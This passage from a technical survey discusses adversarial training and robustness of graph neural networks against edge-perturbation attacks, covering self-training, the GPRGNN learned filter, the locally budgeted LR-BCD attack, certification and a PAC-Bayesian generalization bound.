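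Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora. Self-training alone produced most of the GCN's improvement under attack. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and using it without self-training could reduce robustness. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, on CiteSeer and at other attack strengths.

They then trained a more flexible network, GPRGNN, in the same setting against very strong attacks. Its accuracy on Cora was 82.0 per cent on the original graph and 81.7 per cent after PGD had made as many changes as the graph has edges. The most damaging of the four attacks lowered it only to 80.6 per cent. The network had learned to ignore the edges and predict the first network's labels from the node features, an extreme case of over-robustness that ordinary tests would count as a success.

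Their remedy is an "inductive" test, which removes the validation and test nodes from the training graph and adds them only for evaluation. A stored copy of the training graph then lacks the test nodes' edges. Self-training is harmless here because it no longer labels the test nodes.

### Learned propagation

The architecture limits what adversarial training can achieve. A GCN layer always mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours in proportions set by the nodes' degrees, and the PageRank model uses a fixed weight for each distance. Training can change how these networks transform the features, but not how much weight they give to the neighbours.

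GPRGNN learns those weights. A small neural network first computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features, and the model then applies the kind of graph filter described in the previous section:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\Big).$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the degree-scaled adjacency matrix, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\gamma_k$ is the learned weight for information from $k$ steps away. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the network's output does not depend on the edges.

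A simplified version shows how training can use this freedom. Suppose a node's output is $\gamma_0$ times its own score plus $\gamma_1$ times the mean of its neighbours' scores, and that the node and both its neighbours score 1. If an attacker can replace both neighbours with nodes that score −1, the output falls to $\gamma_0 - \gamma_1$, so robust training has to keep $\gamma_1$ below $\gamma_0$. If the attacker can replace only one neighbour, the mean falls to 0 and the output falls to $\gamma_0$, so the prediction holds for any $\gamma_1$. Training against a wide perturbation set therefore makes the network rely less on neighbouring nodes, while training against a narrower one may not.

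The trained networks behaved much like this. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned weights that almost ignored the graph when trained without local budgets, but it still used the edges when trained with them. On CiteSeer, the filter learned without local budgets even emphasised the differences between neighbours instead of smoothing them out.

### Local budgets in the inner search

PR-BCD enforces only a global budget, so adding local budgets required a new attack, LR-BCD. It makes the same gradient updates to fractional flips as PR-BCD. To enforce the budgets, it goes through the flips from highest value to lowest and accepts a flip in full only if the global budget and the local budgets of both endpoints still have room for it.

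This takes little more time than sorting a list, but the result may not be the best combination. Suppose the candidate flips $u$–$v$, $u$–$w$ and $v$–$x$ have values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and at most one whole edge may change at $u$ and one at $v$. LR-BCD takes $u$–$v$ and then cannot take the other two, which are worth 1.5 together. So local budgets make the perturbation set more realistic, but they also add another reason the search can underestimate the worst case.

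Gosch and colleagues usually set the local budget to half a node's degree, rounded down. A node with a single link then has a budget of zero, so nobody can add or delete an edge at that node, though changes further away can still affect its prediction. More than half of the nodes in Cora-ML have at most two links, so these tests allow very little direct change to many nodes.

### Results on unseen nodes

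The inductive experiments combined self-training with adversarial training at a global budget of 20 per cent. To separate their contributions, the next table gives the accuracy on unseen nodes, averaged over three data splits, after LR-BCD attacked each trained network with a budget of 25 per cent.

| Network and training | CiteSeer | Cora | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 45.3 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
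| GCN, self-training | 54.5 | 57.3 | 55.8 |
| GCN, self-training and adversarial | 56.2 | 58.3 | 59.4 |
| Soft-Median-GDC, ordinary | 61.5 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 50.8 | 61.7 | 57.1 |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 63.7 | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial | 70.1 | 70.0 | 74.4 |

The fully trained GPRGNN is 22 to 26 points more accurate than an ordinary GCN, but adversarial training accounts for only 2 to 9 of those points. The rest comes from the architecture and self-training. On Cora, the gain from adversarial training is within the variation between splits. Adversarial training adds 1 to 4 points for the GCN, which fits the idea that a fixed filter leaves little to adapt. The comparison with the defence Soft-Median-GDC is also uneven, because Soft-Median-GDC had no self-training. On CiteSeer and Cora, GPRGNN outperforms it with self-training alone.

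The training barely lowers accuracy on unchanged graphs. The fully trained GPRGNN scores 73.7 per cent on the unchanged CiteSeer graph, the same as with self-training alone, and loses 1.3 points on Cora-ML. On Squirrel, where neighbours often differ in class, accuracy falls from 40.0 to 37.8 per cent on the unchanged graph but rises from 28.4 to 33.8 per cent under attack.

The budgets are percentages of the test nodes' degrees, so a 25 per cent budget allows an average of only 0.7 changes per test node on Cora-ML. The attack can still concentrate these changes where they do most harm.

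The test attacks were stronger than the training attacks. They ran for at least 400 steps instead of 20, and they targeted the finished network. But both were gradient searches of the same family, so the test attacks may have missed more damaging changes.

The gain also may not hold under a different perturbation set. On CiteSeer, the accuracy of GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD dropped from 70.1 to 60.9 per cent when the test attack had no local budgets. Training without local budgets gave 68.5 per cent against the attack with local budgets and 64.3 per cent against the one without. Gosch and colleagues conclude that each network is most robust to the kind of attack it trained on. That holds on CiteSeer, but on Cora and Cora-ML the network trained without local budgets did better under both attacks. On Cora its clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower, as expected if it relied less on the graph.

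They also certified the networks with sparsity-aware smoothing. On CiteSeer, certified accuracy against three added edges was 1.7 per cent for the ordinary GCN and 69.1 per cent for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. The smoothing noise added each missing edge with probability 0.01 and deleted 60 per cent of the existing ones. In a graph of 2,000 to 3,000 papers, that leaves each paper with 20 to 30 false links and about one real link. A network that classifies most papers correctly under this noise must get most of its information from the papers' words, so the certificate may largely reflect over-robustness.

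One experiment allows a better check, because it used the block model with $K = 1.5$ and most edges joining nodes of different classes. The best classifier that ignores the edges would be right for about 77 per cent of these nodes. Adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 85.5 per cent on clean graphs, so it clearly used the edges. After LR-BCD with a 25 per cent budget, its accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent, which is higher than the 59.6 per cent for ordinary training but lower than what the best classifier could achieve without the edges.

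A round of adversarial training takes roughly forty times as much computation as an ordinary round, because it runs 20 attack steps on the training graph and the same attack on the validation graph. On the arXiv graph, a round took about 10 seconds and less than 20 GB of memory, while PGD-based training would need several terabytes. GPRGNN trained adversarially on that graph with a 10 per cent budget withstood twice as many changes as the ordinary version before its accuracy fell below that of a network that doesn't use edges.

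### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

Training can also reduce sensitivity without searching for a damaging graph. The stability bound in the previous section contains the norm of every weight matrix. One can add these norms to the loss as a penalty, or rescale each matrix after every update so that its norm stays at or below 1. Either method adds little computation, because estimating a matrix norm takes only a few multiplications.

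Small weights alone don't make predictions robust, because scaling down the last layer shrinks the margins and the output changes by the same factor. Robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant, so training has to combine a limit on the norms with a loss that penalizes small margins.

Even then, the guarantee for edge changes can be empty. Take a two-layer GCN without biases or self-links, in which both weight matrices have norm 1. Suppose that all 2,708 nodes have four neighbours and feature vectors of length 1. Deleting one edge gives $\lVert E \rVert \approx 0.27$, so the outputs of all nodes together may change by up to

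$$2 \times 0.27 \times \sqrt{2708} \approx 28.$$

No margin in this network can exceed $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4). The bound falls to 1.5 if we count only the features of the eight nodes whose messages change directly. But an output change of 1.5 can move a margin by 2.1, so the bound cannot certify any prediction against a single deletion. Limiting the norms may well make the network less sensitive in practice, but showing this for edge changes requires an attack or a tighter certificate.

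The results of adversarial training also raise doubts about placing a strict limit on the filter. In the stability theory of Gama and colleagues, a filter is stable if it is integral Lipschitz, which means its response flattens out at large eigenvalues. On CiteSeer, Gosch and colleagues found that training with LR-BCD produced a filter that was less integral Lipschitz than the one from ordinary training, yet more robust to edge changes. The two results are compatible because the theory covers small relative changes in edge weights, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary. But a training method that enforced the condition could exclude filters that work well against added and deleted edges. GPRGNN's training did include a milder restraint, a penalty on large weights $\gamma_k$ that kept them from growing without limit.

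### From training graphs to new graphs

A network can withstand attacks on its training graphs and still fail on new ones. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, derive a bound on this gap for graph classification. Let $R$ be the probability that some allowed change makes the network misclassify a new graph. Let $\hat{R}_\gamma$ be the share of the $m$ training graphs whose worst-case margin is at most $\gamma$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training graphs,

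$$R \;\le\; \hat{R}_\gamma + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{l^2 K (B+\varepsilon)^2 \beta^{2l} \lVert w \rVert^2 + \ln\frac{m(l+1)}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 m}}\right).$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers, $K$ the number of classes and $B$ the largest length of a node's feature vector. An attacker may change each feature vector by up to $\varepsilon$. The vector $w$ contains all the weights, and $\beta$ depends on the norms of the weight matrices. (A slightly different formula covers the special case in which the layers neither amplify nor damp the signal.)

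The PAC-Bayesian argument starts by adding random noise to the weights. If the margins barely change, many networks with nearby weights perform equally well, so the exact weights carry little information about the particular training graphs. Good results on those graphs are then unlikely to be due to chance. Liang and colleagues add that the output has only $K$ numbers, so to first order at most $K$ directions in each weight matrix affect it. This reduces a factor in earlier bounds from $h \log(lh)$ to $K$, where $h$ is the width of the widest layer and $l$ is the number of layers. For three layers, 64 features and two classes, the factor falls from about 336 to 2, which makes the square root of the bound's main term about 13 times smaller.

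The improved factor deserves some caution because a lemma in its derivation, as printed, equates the change in output with the derivative times the change in weights, whatever the size of the change. That is exact only if the output is linear in the weights. For example, if a network multiplies two weights and both rise from 1 to 2, the product rises by 3, but the calculation using the derivative at the starting point gives 2.

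The bound is also far too large to be useful for small datasets. For a network with three layers, two classes, features of length 1, a margin of 1 and weight matrices of norm 1, the constants from the proof give a second term above 10 when there are 188 training graphs, the number of molecules in MUTAG. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for a dataset of this size. The formula can still suggest which properties help, such as small weight norms and large margins.

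The bound is even less informative about edge changes. The attacker may choose any adjacency matrix, and the proof uses only the fact that the degree-scaled matrix always has a norm of at most 1, so the second term is the same whether one edge changes or all of them do. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish between patterns of edge changes and suggest studying the difference between the old and new matrices instead.

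If every graph on the same atoms is allowed, the first term, $\hat{R}_\gamma$, can be small only if the network classifies nearly every training molecule correctly however its atoms are connected. Such a network would be over-robust whenever the bonds matter for the class. The proof should also work for a smaller perturbation set, which would lower $\hat{R}_\gamma$ and leave the second term unchanged. Evaluating the bound would still require computing the worst-case margins on the training graphs exactly or using a certificate. An attack could miss some failures and make $\hat{R}_\gamma$ too low, which would invalidate the bound.
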